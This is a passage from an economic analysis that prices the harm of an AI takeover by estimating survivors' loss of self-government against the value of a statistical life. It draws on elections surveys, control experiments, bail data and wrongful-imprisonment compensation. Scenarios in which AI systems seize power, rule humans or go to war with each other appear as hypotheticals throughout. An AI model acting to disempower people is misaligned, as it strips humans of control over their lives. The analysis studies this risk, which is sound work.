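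By November 2026 Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, was much more worried about how soon a takeover might come. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto there was a high risk of one within three years, and that it was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk for the next year alone closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, and said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if they lived.

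He did not give a new death share, but one of his remarks suggests what it might be. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada. If the chance of takeover is one half, and takeovers account for nearly all deaths from AI accidents, the death share would have to be about one half or more for AI to overtake cancer.

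### What surveys have asked

The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites can't supply a death share. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, invited people who had published at leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 of them responded in October 2023, a response rate of 15 percent. The relevant questions asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues varied the cause and the period, and each version went to only some of the respondents:

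| Cause and period | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers do not separate extinction from survival under AI rule. The word "similarly" makes them harder to interpret, because some respondents may have excluded a comfortable takeover as less severe than extinction. The wording also seems to affect the numbers. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it should not be more probable than AI advances causing the outcome in any way, but its median is twice as high.

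Later surveys have repeated the combined question. Kauk (2026) put it to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent among the researchers. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what humans have written, including published polls. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version to a self-selected audience at Harvard, whose median answer was between 40 and 60 percent.

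*quick polls on agi doom* (2025), a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum in December, asked separately about mass loss of life and disempowerment without mass loss of life. The median probability of each, given artificial general intelligence, was 15 percent. If takeovers caused all the mass deaths, about half of takeovers would involve no mass deaths. But only 12 people answered the question about deaths, and apparently no more than seven answered the one about disempowerment. The poll is better evidence that people mean different things by doom. About 80 percent of the 21 people who answered a question about its definition did not count disempowerment, so the probability of doom given by someone with their definition would exclude a takeover that killed no one.

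### Deaths that come later

People who survived a takeover would depend on the AI systems' continued willingness to keep them alive. One commenter on the Forum poll argued that such arrangements do not last, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way end up dead. Some survivors could also die later if the systems' goals changed, if two of the systems went to war, or if they neglected the machinery that kept a shelter habitable. Greenblatt observes that human organisations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, though AI systems might do better.

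A small yearly risk adds up. If survivors face an extra 1 percent chance each year of dying from violence or neglect, the chance that a given person dies this way within 40 years, ignoring other causes of death, is:

**1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33 percent**

A takeover that killed nobody in its first year would then have a death share of 0.33 over 40 years. If half of humanity died at the start, the share would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.33). If the extra risk were 0.1 percent a year, only about 4 percent of the initial survivors would die from it over the same period.

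Analysts can use the VSL to price these deaths because yearly risks of 0.1 or 1 percent are much closer to the risks used to estimate it than a one-off 50 percent chance of death. With a VSL of $10 million, the 1 percent risk costs a survivor $100,000 in the first year. Over 40 years, the expected cost is about $3.3 million, or $2.0 million if later years are discounted at 3 percent. Valuing the life-years lost would give a lower figure, because someone killed at 79 loses less time than someone killed at 41.

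A forecast of the share of people who would die needs to state the period it covers, because counting only the first year would miss nearly all of this harm. Christiano's 11 percent covers deaths within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, while Greenblatt counts extinction if a takeover causes it within 300 years. The 300-year period is longer than necessary for a calculation about people now alive. If the AI systems let everyone live out a normal lifespan but prevented any more births, humanity would be extinct within 300 years even though nobody now living had died early.

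The yearly risk might also change over time. Christiano's argument about resources suggests that it would fall once the AI systems were secure, because strong systems could guard against people using less than a trillionth of their resources. But he expected war between AI systems to be the greater danger, and nothing people did would make such a war less likely. Whatever the risk, survivors would know that their rulers could kill them at any time. Someone who lived with that fear until 90 would not appear in the death share, so the harm from the fear belongs in *w*.

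## Surveys that ask people to trade self-government for income

If about half of humanity would survive a takeover, as several forecasters guess, the total loss depends heavily on *w*, the survivors' loss as a fraction of the value of a statistical life (VSL). Nobody has lived under AI rule, so analysts have to infer *w* from similar choices. Some of the closest come from surveys that ask people to choose between a society with free elections and a higher income in a society without them.

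### The price of elections in three countries

*Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. About 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States took part online in late 2021 and early 2022. Each person saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, picked one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies differed in whether people chose the national government through free elections and in how much the respondent would earn. They also differed in average income, inequality, public health care and whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead. An American might have had to choose between earning $4,800 a month with free elections and $7,500 a month without them.

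Because the features vary at random, analysts can estimate the effect of each one separately and convert it into a dollar value. If, on average, free elections add 2 points to a society's rating and an extra $1,000 a month for the respondent adds 1 point, then elections are worth $2,000 a month.

By this method, the average Brazilian would give up free elections for extra personal income equal to 168 percent of the national average, compared with 236 percent in France and 219 percent in the United States. Average American income was $6,000 a month, so the American amount was $13,165 a month, plus or minus roughly $4,600. Americans would give up a public health system for 54 percent of average income, about a quarter of what they wanted for elections. The French wanted 200 percent for public health care, almost as much as for elections.

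Respondents disagreed a good deal, which these averages don't show. Adserà and colleagues estimate that if two societies differed only in whether they held elections, about three-quarters of respondents would prefer the one that did. Most of the others opposed elections only weakly. In a simulation, a majority of Americans switched to the society without elections only when their own and their country's income rose by about 500 percent, compared with about 400 percent in Brazil and France. But the simulation relies on only 14 ratings per person, and some of its results look like noise. For example, about 40 percent of French respondents seemed to dislike living in a richer country even if they were richer themselves.

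### Eight countries and the price of safety

*The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026) reports a larger survey, conducted in spring 2025, of 13,457 people in eight countries. The samples in China and India came only from cities. Each person judged eight pairs of societies, which now also differed in whether people were rarely, occasionally or frequently afraid to walk alone at night. Respondents then said how many days in 100 each of these words meant to them, so that the researchers could price one extra day without fear. On average, Americans took "rarely" to mean 22 days in 100 and "frequently" to mean 71. Multiplying the price of one day by that 49-day gap gives the price of moving from a society where people are frequently afraid to one where they rarely are.

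The table shows the extra income that would make up for losing each good, as a percentage of the national average:

| Country | Free elections (from choices) | Free elections (from ratings) | Being rarely rather than frequently afraid (from choices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 196 | 186 | 114 |
| United States | 125 | 110 | 136 |
| Mexico | 104 | 96 | 104 |
| South Africa | 96 | 70 | 95 |
| Philippines | 78 | 62 | 78 |
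| India | 58 | 61 | 101 |
| Singapore | 43 | 49 | 132 |
| China | 26 | 31 | 63 |

Free elections raised the chance that an American would choose a society by 26.2 percentage points, and extra income equal to the national average raised it by 21.0 points. Dividing the first by the second gives the 125 percent in the table, or $7,501 a month. Using the ratings instead gives $6,569. The paper's abstract puts the American price at twice average income, which fits these results only if it means total income rather than the extra amount.

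The price of safety varies about twofold between countries, while the price of elections varies more than sevenfold. Americans, Mexicans, South Africans and Filipinos value elections and safe streets about equally, while Argentines value elections much more than safe streets. People in India, China and Singapore value safety between 1.7 and 3 times as much as elections. At those prices, AI rulers who abolished elections but ended street crime would leave a frightened person in Singapore better off, if nothing else changed, and that person's *w* would be negative. But only about 5 percent of respondents in Singapore and China said they were frequently afraid to walk alone at night, so most of them would lose elections and gain little safety.

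Where people live matters more for how they value elections than for how they value money or safety. Adserà and colleagues explained about 85 percent of the variation in their estimates of how much each person valued elections. Country accounted for more than half of that explained variation, compared with less than a third for income and for safety. An American *w* may therefore suit a US agency that counts only benefits to Americans, but not an analysis that covers the whole world.

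### Converting the price into a disempowerment weight

The American price in the three-country survey, $13,165 a month, is about $158,000 a year. Over the 40 years that an average adult might have left, discounted at 3 percent, that adds up to about $3.65 million. Dividing by a VSL of $10 million gives:

***w* = 3.65 / 10 = 0.37**

By this estimate, losing free elections for life is slightly more than a third as bad as dying. The same calculation with the eight-country survey gives a *w* of 0.21 from choices and 0.18 from ratings. Using the Department of Health and Human Services' VSL of $14.1 million instead lowers the three figures to 0.26, 0.15 and 0.13.

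For other countries, the conversion requires a local VSL. A VSL of $10 million is about 139 times the average annual income in the American survey. If the VSL is the same multiple of income everywhere, each 100 percent of average income in the table corresponds to a *w* of about 0.17. That gives a *w* of 0.33 for Argentina and 0.04 for China. If China's VSL were half that multiple of income, its *w* would double to about 0.09.

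The Chinese figure also measures something different, because the survey asked people to value free elections for their national government, which they do not have. An AI takeover would instead take whatever influence they have over their human rulers, and the survey did not measure how much income that influence is worth to them.

### How the range of incomes affects the price

In the three-country survey, the personal incomes on offer ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so two societies could differ by at most 45 percent of average income. The estimated American price was 219 percent. That estimate assumes that each extra dollar counts as much as the one before, even far beyond the range of the data.

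A narrow range of incomes could make the price too high, because respondents may pay little attention to small differences and so seem to care less about money than they do. The eight-country survey offered incomes from about 0.3 to 2.8 times the national average, and the American price fell by half. The wider range may not be the only reason, because the later survey also added safety to the list of features and recruited people through a different company. The price also depends on which answers within that survey the analyst uses. Using only the first pair that each American saw gives a higher price, 216 percent, mainly because income influenced people's first choice less than their later ones.

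Diminishing returns to money could make the price too low. In the eight-country survey, going from half the average income to the full average raised a society's rating by about half a point, while going from 2 to 2.5 times the average hardly changed it. Adserà and colleagues also fitted a curve that allows for this. For Americans, income raises the chance of choosing a society by:

**0.541*y* − 0.120*y*²**

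Here *y* is the respondent's income as a multiple of the national average. The curve peaks when *y* is about 2.25, where the chance is only 19 points higher than at average income. Elections add 26 points, so on this curve no raise would persuade an American with an average income to accept the certain loss of elections. The same person would give up about 68 percent of their income to keep elections if they were otherwise sure to end. The peak is partly an artefact, since a curve of this shape has to turn down somewhere and people presumably don't mind being richer. But the example shows how much willingness to pay and willingness to accept can differ when the loss is large and certain.

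The VSL is a rate for small risks, so it is best compared with the rate at which people would trade a little money for a small cut in the chance of losing elections. For an American on average income, the curve rises by about 3 points for each extra 10 percent of average income. At that rate, 26 points are worth about 87 percent of average income, or $5,200 a month, and *w* is about 0.14. The curve for ratings gives almost the same answer. The estimate of 0.14 is probably the most consistent one the two surveys can provide, because it treats elections and death the same way. It is less than half the 0.37 from the earlier survey.

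### Losing elections and losing control to AI

The choices in both surveys were hypothetical. It is easier to favour elections when doing so doesn't mean giving up any real income, so *w* is probably too high. Adserà and colleagues asked people to choose between whole societies because people hide undemocratic opinions when asked about them directly. This makes such opinions less conspicuous, but it doesn't correct for the income being hypothetical.

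Comparing elections with another good in the same survey could avoid this problem, because people who take hypothetical money lightly would inflate both prices. The comparison with safety already does this, but estimating *w* requires a comparison with death. A conjoint experiment that also varied each society's yearly risk of death could provide that comparison without using money.

Respondents also presumably imagined human rulers. A human dictator grows old and depends on soldiers and officials who might rebel. AI rulers might have neither weakness, and many people would find it worse to live under something that isn't human. Estimates of *w* based on the surveys may therefore be too low. But some people might prefer a competent AI system to a corrupt or cruel dictator, and for them the estimates would be too high.

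Nothing in the surveys suggested that elections had ended everywhere or forever, so a respondent could imagine emigrating to a democracy or hope for a revolution. Because a takeover would remove both possibilities, the surveys also make *w* too low here. The extra income would presumably last for as long as the country had no elections, so the length of the loss matters less than it may seem. But the price leaves out the harm of knowing that the loss can never end and that one's children will inherit it. Present-generation accounting can include that harm, since living parents feel it.

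Elections are also only part of what people might lose. The survey did not mention free speech, independent courts or the right to choose one's own work. If respondents took the description literally, their price covers political power but not personal autonomy, and *w* is too low for a takeover that removes both. Adserà and colleagues think a broader definition of democracy would probably have raised the price. But many respondents may have assumed that a country without elections would also have censorship and secret police. In that case the price already includes some loss of autonomy and is too high for AI rulers who leave people alone.

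Most of these differences suggest the true *w* is higher than the surveys imply, but the use of hypothetical money suggests it is lower. The surveys offer no way to measure either effect. The uncorrected estimates for Americans run from 0.14 to 0.37, and a correction could easily change *w* by more than the gap between them.

### Polls on independence and on control of AI

Votes on national independence pose a similar choice. Many Scots considering independence in 2014 had to weigh self-rule against a possible fall in income, and Greenlanders who want independence from Denmark would have to replace a large annual grant. A poll that attached a sum of money to either choice would put a price on national self-rule, but it would leave out most of what a takeover threatens, because Scots who stay in the United Kingdom still vote for its parliament, and Greenlanders elect both their own parliament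 and two members of Denmark's. The poll would measure how much people care about which group of humans governs them, and some people who care little about that might still pay a great deal to keep humans in charge.

Polls about AI show strong support for human control but do not measure what people would give up for it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 78 percent preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI, while 14 percent preferred no regulation. In the same survey, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with little difference between the parties, and 84 percent agreed that Congress should make sure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed.

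People give up nothing by agreeing with such statements, and they often agree simply because a pollster has put the statement to them. Ordinary surveys about democracy have the same weakness. More than 90 percent of people in almost every country say they prefer democracy to the alternatives, but the conjoint experiments found that the price they put on it ranges from a quarter of average income to more than twice that income. The price that supporters of an off switch put on it could vary just as widely.

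No survey appears to have asked people what they would pay to avoid losing control to AI. Economists' willingness-to-pay figures in this field come from models. The figure Jones uses, for example, follows from the official value of a life. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates that a benevolent planner would give up at least 70 percent of yearly consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. One version of that model adds a 10 percent risk that AI systems can no longer be corrected. The planner would then give up more, but only because the model assumes that such systems cause extinction 50 years later.

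Researchers could ask directly by adapting the conjoint experiments. They would describe imaginary societies with either human or AI rulers, whom citizens either could or could not remove. They would also specify whether the arrangement was permanent and worldwide, and how much freedom people kept in their daily lives. Comparing removable with irremovable human rulers would show how much people value political power, and comparing irremovable humans with irremovable AI systems would show whether people care that their rulers are human. If the societies also varied in a small yearly risk of death, the same answers would give *w* for several kinds of takeover, from comfortable neglect to close control.

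## What people give up to keep control of their own choices

Unlike surveys about imaginary societies, experiments can put real money at stake. People choose whether to make a decision themselves or hand it over, and are paid according to the result. People who post bail or emigrate may give up much more, including their savings, homes or careers. But most people want control partly because they expect to choose well for themselves, and AI rulers might choose better. To put a price on what survivors would lose under such rulers, researchers have to separate how much people value control itself from how much they value the better results they expect from it.

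### Betting on one's own answers

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a quiz to measure how much money people give up to keep control. Participants briefly saw the questions they would answer later and those an anonymous partner would answer. They estimated the chance of a correct answer to each, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates. They learned only afterwards that they would choose between pairs of bets. One bet paid $20 if they got a particular question right, and the other paid $20 if their partner got a different question right. A participant who gives herself a 50 percent chance and her partner 55 percent, but still bets on herself, gives up $1 of expected winnings (5% × $20) to keep control.

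Participants would have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time if they had always picked the bet they thought more likely to pay, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. Overconfidence cannot explain the gap, because it is already included in their estimates of each bet's chances. On average they gave up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings from the bets, or $0.62 to $1.19 according to Owens, Grossman and Fackler's 2012 draft. The lower figure is based on the assumption that people place no value on control unless they clearly paid to have it or to avoid it.

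The draft also shows that people kept control mainly when doing so reduced their chance of winning only slightly. When the two chances differed by more than 20 percentage points, almost everyone took the better bet. The most common premium was zero, and a few participants accepted worse odds to avoid betting on themselves. Some people may also have disliked betting on a stranger they knew little about. To test this, the experimenters gave 26 participants more information, including their partner's score on an earlier quiz. The excess of bets on oneself nearly vanished in this group, but the average premium per person was higher than in the other groups, so the test does not settle whether this dislike played a part.

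An earlier experiment by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz separated the two motives differently. Participants could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or let a partner choose both. They stated the least effort the partner would have to put in for them to hand over the decision. At that level of effort, they treated keeping control and giving it up as equally good gambles. Later they priced the same two gambles with no decision to make, and most put a higher price on the one from giving up control, so they had been accepting a worse gamble in order to decide. But the decision also affected the partner's earnings, so some of them may have accepted the worse gamble to have power over someone else.

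Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, removed that complication. They adjusted the prize in one of two lotteries until a participant seemed to like both equally, then asked what the participant would pay to choose between them instead of letting another person choose. Someone who likes both equally has no material reason to pay, but the 1,422 participants paid 5 percent of the lottery's expected value on average.

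That average includes people with opposite preferences. About 54 percent of participants paid an average of 14 percent of the expected value to choose for themselves. Another 27 percent paid an average of 9 percent to have someone else choose, and the rest paid nothing either way. If people were similarly divided over larger decisions, some survivors of a takeover would be glad to have fewer choices to make, and an average *w* would combine their gains with other people's losses.

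### Handing decisions to AI

People are also reluctant to hand decisions to AI systems, though often less so than to hand them to another person. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants delegated too few decisions to both an AI system and a human, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to use the AI system. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people may avoid algorithms less because they distrust AI than because they dislike giving up a decision to anyone.

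In the bargaining games of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people could use AI in several ways. They gained most when an AI system negotiated for them, but only 19 percent preferred this, while 44 percent preferred an AI adviser that left the decision to them. Those who chose the adviser mostly said they wanted to stay in control. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about tasks at work and at home, respondents often wanted AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say.

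People give up control more readily when they don't want to be responsible for the result. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked people to choose between a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. Before choosing, some participants could pass the decision to an AI system, and others could pass it to another participant. In the larger of two studies, with about 4,800 Germans and Americans, 27.8 percent of those offered the AI system passed the decision on, as did 18.3 percent of those offered a human. Of those who found the decision very difficult, 41.0 percent passed it on, compared with 16.8 percent of those who found it very easy.

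Some participants made a real decision, which the experimenters had a one-in-ten chance of carrying out, and others made a hypothetical one. Real consequences raised the share who chose the AI system from 25.9 to 29.7 percent and lowered the share who chose a human from 20.7 to 15.9 percent. Participants also rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could hand it a real decision, which suggests that some were looking for a reason to do so. But the donation didn't affect their own pay, so the experiment measures how much people want to avoid making a hard choice for others. It provides little evidence of how they would feel if an AI system decided where they lived.

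Two other experiments suggest when people will give up choices about their own money or plans. Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022) found in *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?* that people give up a choice more readily when they are less sure what they would choose. In a lottery experiment that TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarises, most people were willing from the start to let an algorithm maximise their expected winnings, but fewer would use one that tried to predict what they would have chosen.

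Freundt and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which a coin toss, instead of another person, made any choice the participant gave up. The average premium for choosing for oneself fell by half. People may therefore dislike giving up a choice partly because another human will make it. If that carries over to AI, the same loss of control might bother some people less under AI rulers than under a human dictator.

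In all these experiments, though, participants could refuse. Someone who pays to hand over a decision still chooses who makes it, much as the players in Bales's example consent to their coach's power. A takeover would remove the power to refuse, so even people who happily delegate to AI today might give up a good deal to prevent it.

### What defendants pay to stay out of jail

Bail lets defendants pay to avoid a much larger loss of control, which is being held in jail until trial. When a court sets different bail amounts for similar defendants, economists can compare how many pay at each amount and infer how much defendants value their freedom. In *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* (2011), Abrams and Rohlfs used data from a randomised bail experiment in Philadelphia to estimate that the typical defendant would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom.

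At that rate, a year of freedom is worth about $4,100. Over 40 years, with later years discounted at 3 percent, the total is about $94,000. Dividing by a VSL of $10 million gives:

***w* = 94,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.009**

Taken literally, the estimate of what defendants would pay to avoid jail implies that spending the rest of one's life there is less than 1 percent as bad as dying. Doubling the estimate to allow for inflation would still leave the figure below 2 percent. By the survey estimates, losing elections alone is at least 14 percent as bad as dying. In the eight-country survey, Americans wanted about $22,000 in extra income to make up for 90 days without free elections, roughly 22 times what the defendants would pay to avoid 90 days in jail.

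Few people would rather be jailed than lose the vote, so most of this difference must come from how the two studies measured value. Survey respondents named hypothetical sums, while defendants had to raise real money, often quickly. Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, counts both lost earnings and mental suffering among the harms of being jailed before trial. But Abrams and Rohlfs's figure of $1,000 for 90 days is only $11 a day, about an hour and a half's pay at $7.25 an hour, the federal minimum wage when their study was published. Any defendant with a job would lose more than that in wages alone.

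Poverty and limits on borrowing can explain such a low figure. Suppose ten defendants would each repay $10,000 out of future wages to spend 90 days at home instead of in jail. Eight can raise no more than $800, and nobody will lend them the rest. If bail is $1,000, only two pay. An economist who looks only at who paid would conclude that most of the group values 90 days of freedom at less than $1,000, when all ten value it at $10,000.

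Bail also buys more than time at home. *Distortion of Justice* (2016), another study of Philadelphia, found that detention before trial makes defendants more likely to plead guilty, to be convicted and to receive a jail or prison sentence. If defendants know this, some of the $1,000 pays for a better chance in court, and the price of 90 days of freedom is lower still. But that better chance is also another strong reason to pay, which makes it more likely that those who did not pay could not afford to.

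Dividing a poor person's payment by the national VSL further distorts the result, because poor people also have less to spend on their own safety. If the typical defendant lived on $10,000 a year and the VSL rose in proportion to income, the defendant's own VSL would be about $1.4 million, and the *w* for life in jail would be about 0.07. This figure adjusts for income, but it is still implausibly low, because a lack of cash reduces what someone can pay for bail this week much more than what they would pay for safety over many years. Compensation for wrongful imprisonment avoids this problem because the state pays it.

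The bail estimate is therefore best read as a lower bound. People with very little money will give up a meaningful sum for three months of freedom, and the estimate does not measure how much more they would pay if they could.

### Leaving a country that has become less free

Emigrants pay for political freedom over a much longer period than defendants pay for bail. After Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, many residents had to weigh their careers and family ties against life in a freer country. Suppose a nurse earns $60,000 a year in Hong Kong and expects to earn $45,000 in Britain. If she moves, and nothing else differs between the two places, she values the extra freedom at at least $15,000 a year.

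Someone who leaves Hong Kong may also care about schools, housing or the risk of arrest for something she has already said. A colleague who values freedom just as much may stay because of elderly parents or because no country offers a visa. Counting only emigrants would therefore overstate what the average resident would pay for freedom, while treating everyone who stayed as content would understate it. Hong Kong's residents had also never chosen their chief executive by popular vote. Much of what they lost was freedom to protest, publish and organise, so a price inferred from emigration would cover more than elections.

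Being able to leave also limits how much a loss of freedom at home can cost someone. If the nurse can regain her freedom by moving, at a cost of $15,000 a year, she has no reason of her own to pay more than that to keep it in Hong Kong, even if she would pay $40,000 to avoid living without it anywhere. A worldwide takeover would leave nowhere to move to, so an estimate based on emigration could fall well short of the loss, even for people who had been able to leave.

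### From one choice to a lifetime

The laboratory premiums can also be scaled up, though this is more speculative. An American with the average income in the three-country survey earns $72,000 a year. If they would give up 5 to 15 percent of that to keep control of how they earn and spend it, losing that control would cost them the equivalent of $3,600 to $10,800 a year. Over 40 years, discounted at 3 percent, that comes to $83,000 to $250,000, or a *w* of roughly 0.01 to 0.025.

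This calculation assumes that the premium grows in proportion to the stakes. Freundt and colleagues repeated their experiment with Swiss students for much more money, and the premium was not significantly different as a share of the stakes. But the students still gave up only about 0.2 Swiss francs on average, and nobody has tested whether people would give up the same share of a salary.

Adding up single choices may also miss most of the loss. Someone who lets a partner answer one quiz question can still answer the next one and make every other decision that day. Losing the last few choices could matter far more than losing one in a thousand, since the last few include whom to live with and what to believe. The experiments also deliberately removed the main practical reason people want control, which is that others may choose badly or selfishly for them. The scaled-up premium could therefore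 apply, at most, to rulers who always chose as well for people as those people would have chosen for themselves. Under any other rulers, *w* would also have to include the harm from worse decisions.

Controlling one's own bet also differs from having a share in governing a country. A voter almost never decides an election, so people probably value elections for some reason other than the pleasure of determining the result. The laboratory premium is closer to a measure of how much people value personal autonomy, while the surveys measured how much they value political power. If the two losses can be added, the premium would raise the most consistent survey estimate from 0.14 to between 0.15 and 0.17. But the premium amounted to a few cents or dollars, and participants lived in a society that protected their other freedoms, and they could leave the laboratory at any time.

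## Prices set by governments and courts, and what AI safety rules count

Governments have put prices on lost freedom for people wrongly imprisoned, held in servitude or abused in custody. Unlike bail payments, these prices do not depend on how much cash the victim can raise. Most of the money is for injury, illness and lost time, and very little is clearly for the loss of freedom.

### Compensation for wrongful imprisonment

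Under federal law (GovInfo), a court can award up to $50,000 for each year of wrongful imprisonment, or up to $100,000 a year if the person had been sentenced to death. The $50,000 limit dates from 2004, and the Wyoming Legislature (2016) put it at $63,000 after inflation. The legislature also counted 31 states with their own compensation laws. Colorado pays $70,000 for each year in prison, plus $50,000 for each year on death row, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. It also pays $25,000 for each year spent on parole, probation or the sex offender register after release.

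These sums convert easily into a yearly *w*, the loss from a year without freedom as a fraction of the value of a year of life. A VSL of $10 million, spread over 40 years and discounted at 3 percent, works out at about $433,000 a year. For the federal cap:

**yearly *w* = 50,000 / 433,000 = 0.12**

If the loss continued for life at the same yearly price, the lifetime *w* would also be 0.12.

| Payment | Dollars a year | Yearly *w* |
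|---|---|---|
| Federal cap, prison | 50,000 | 0.12 |
| Colorado, prison | 70,000 | 0.16 |
| Colorado, parole, probation or register | 25,000 | 0.06 |

The federal figure is about 13 times the estimate from bail, but it is hard to say how much of it compensates for lost liberty, because the cap is a single sum for lost wages, suffering and everything else. A full-time worker on the federal minimum wage would have earned about $15,000 in the year, which leaves $35,000 for the rest. For someone who would have earned $72,000, the cap is less than the lost wages.

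Colorado's parole payment is more informative about the cost of a takeover, because life under rulers whom nobody can remove is closer to parole than to prison. People on parole live at home and can usually work, but officials can restrict where they go and send them back to prison. The payment presumably also covers the stigma of a false conviction, which survivors of a takeover would not suffer.

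Legislators chose all these amounts, and no prisoner agreed to them in advance. Few people would accept a year in prison for $50,000, so the cap is probably well below willingness to accept. It is also lower than the $90,000 a year in extra income that Americans in the eight-country survey wanted for giving up free elections. A prisoner loses far more than free elections, so the survey price is too high, the statutory one is too low, or quite possibly both.

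### The unit cost of modern slavery

*The economic and social costs of modern slavery* (Reed, Roe and colleagues, 2018), a report for the UK Home Office, estimated that each victim costs society £328,720 on average. Among the crimes the Home Office had priced, only homicide cost more, at £3.2 million. Physical and emotional harm accounts for £271,190 of the total and lost work and time for £47,040. The remaining £10,500 or so covers prevention, health care, victim services and law enforcement.

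Reed and colleagues priced the harm by multiplying four numbers for each kind of injury or illness: how likely a victim is to suffer it, how much it lowers health-related quality of life, how long it lasts, and £70,000, the value of a year in full health. Household surveys rarely reach enslaved people, so the researchers interviewed 17 support workers and four police officers about typical cases. The interviewees thought that labour and sexual exploitation typically lasted nine months and domestic servitude two years, and that nearly all victims suffered depression and anxiety. Reed and colleagues assumed that the depression continued for five years after release. As a result, £256,940 of the £268,450 in harm to a victim of labour exploitation is emotional.

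They acknowledge that this method cannot capture freedom, autonomy or relationships. The closest it comes to pricing liberty is the charge for lost time. Reed and colleagues put a price of £5.54, the Department for Transport's figure for travel outside work, on each hour that a victim would not have spent working. They counted all 24 hours of the day. Lost wages and lost time together came to £98,890 for two years of domestic servitude, or about £49,400 a year. Dividing by £70,000 gives a yearly *w* of 0.71 before counting any harm to health.

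In their calculation, depression, anxiety and fear together take another 56 percent off the value of each year. Adding that gives a *w* of about 1.27, which would make a year of servitude worse than a year of being dead. Some forms of slavery may be that bad. But the sum probably overstates the loss, because it includes sleep as stolen time and subtracts the full value of hours already marked down for misery.

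Very little of this price applies to a takeover in which people live comfortably. If their rulers leave them alone, they would keep their time and perhaps their health, so the charges for harm and lost time could both fall to almost nothing.

### Abuse in prison, and a value with no price

People in prison have already lost their liberty but can still lose control over their own bodies. The US Department of Justice had to price that further loss when it issued national standards to prevent rape in prisons and jails. Its *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) values sparing one adult the most serious category of abuse at $310,000 by one method and $480,000 by another.

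The lower figure is based on willingness to pay, as measured by a survey that asked Americans whether they would vote for a charge on every household in their community to prevent one crime in ten. The higher figure is an estimate of what would compensate a victim. The department started from a Minnesota study that put the cost of rape at $201,865 per adult victim. Of that, $171,389 was for suffering and lost quality of life, inferred from jury awards and settlements. The department then adjusted the parts for prison, for example by doubling the cost of mental health care and allowing for the repeated abuse that many prisoners suffer.

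One of the adjustments is for being in someone else's power. For the more serious cases of unwanted sexual touching, the department started with $270 for suffering and tripled it because a prisoner cannot get away from the abuser. The factor of three looks more like a judgement than a measurement. The department did not adjust the suffering figure for rape, although it quoted an expert who thought confinement made the harm worse.

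A group that commented on the draft asked the department to double the willingness-to-pay figure, because the government has a special duty to people in its custody. The department agreed that abuse in prison has a constitutional dimension that the same crime elsewhere lacks, but it left the figure unchanged because it found no evidence for any particular increase. It wrote that human dignity and equality "stand paramount" among the benefits it could not quantify.

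The department justified the standards without pricing those values by using a break-even analysis, in which an agency calculates how large a benefit must be to cover the cost and then judges whether that benefit is plausible. Full compliance would cost $468.5 million a year. At the department's prices, the standards would cover this cost if they reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1 percent of the 209,400 people it estimated had suffered abuse in 2008. The department thought this reduction was reasonable to expect and that considering dignity strengthened the case.

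An agency can also apply the break-even method to the unpriced value itself. Suppose the standards had spared only 1,000 people a year. At about $280,000 each, the average implied by the department's break-even figure, that benefit would be worth $280 million, which is $188 million less than the standards' annual cost. US prisons, jails and juvenile facilities held about 2.4 million people at the time, so the standards would still break even if living with less fear and more dignity was worth $78 a year to each of them. An official can judge whether it is worth that much without knowing its full value in dollars.

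One could likewise ask how large *w* would have to be for a measure against AI takeover to be worth its cost. The answer is most useful when it is extreme. If a measure passes with a *w* of 0.001, nobody needs to settle what self-government is worth, and if it needs a *w* of 5, few people would defend it. A required *w* of 0.2 is within the range people dispute. Break-even analysis also still requires an estimate of how much the measure reduces the risk, which for AI is at least as uncertain as the value of freedom.

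### The guidance that US agencies follow now

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, still requires federal agencies to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* notes that the current administration has formally endorsed the order.

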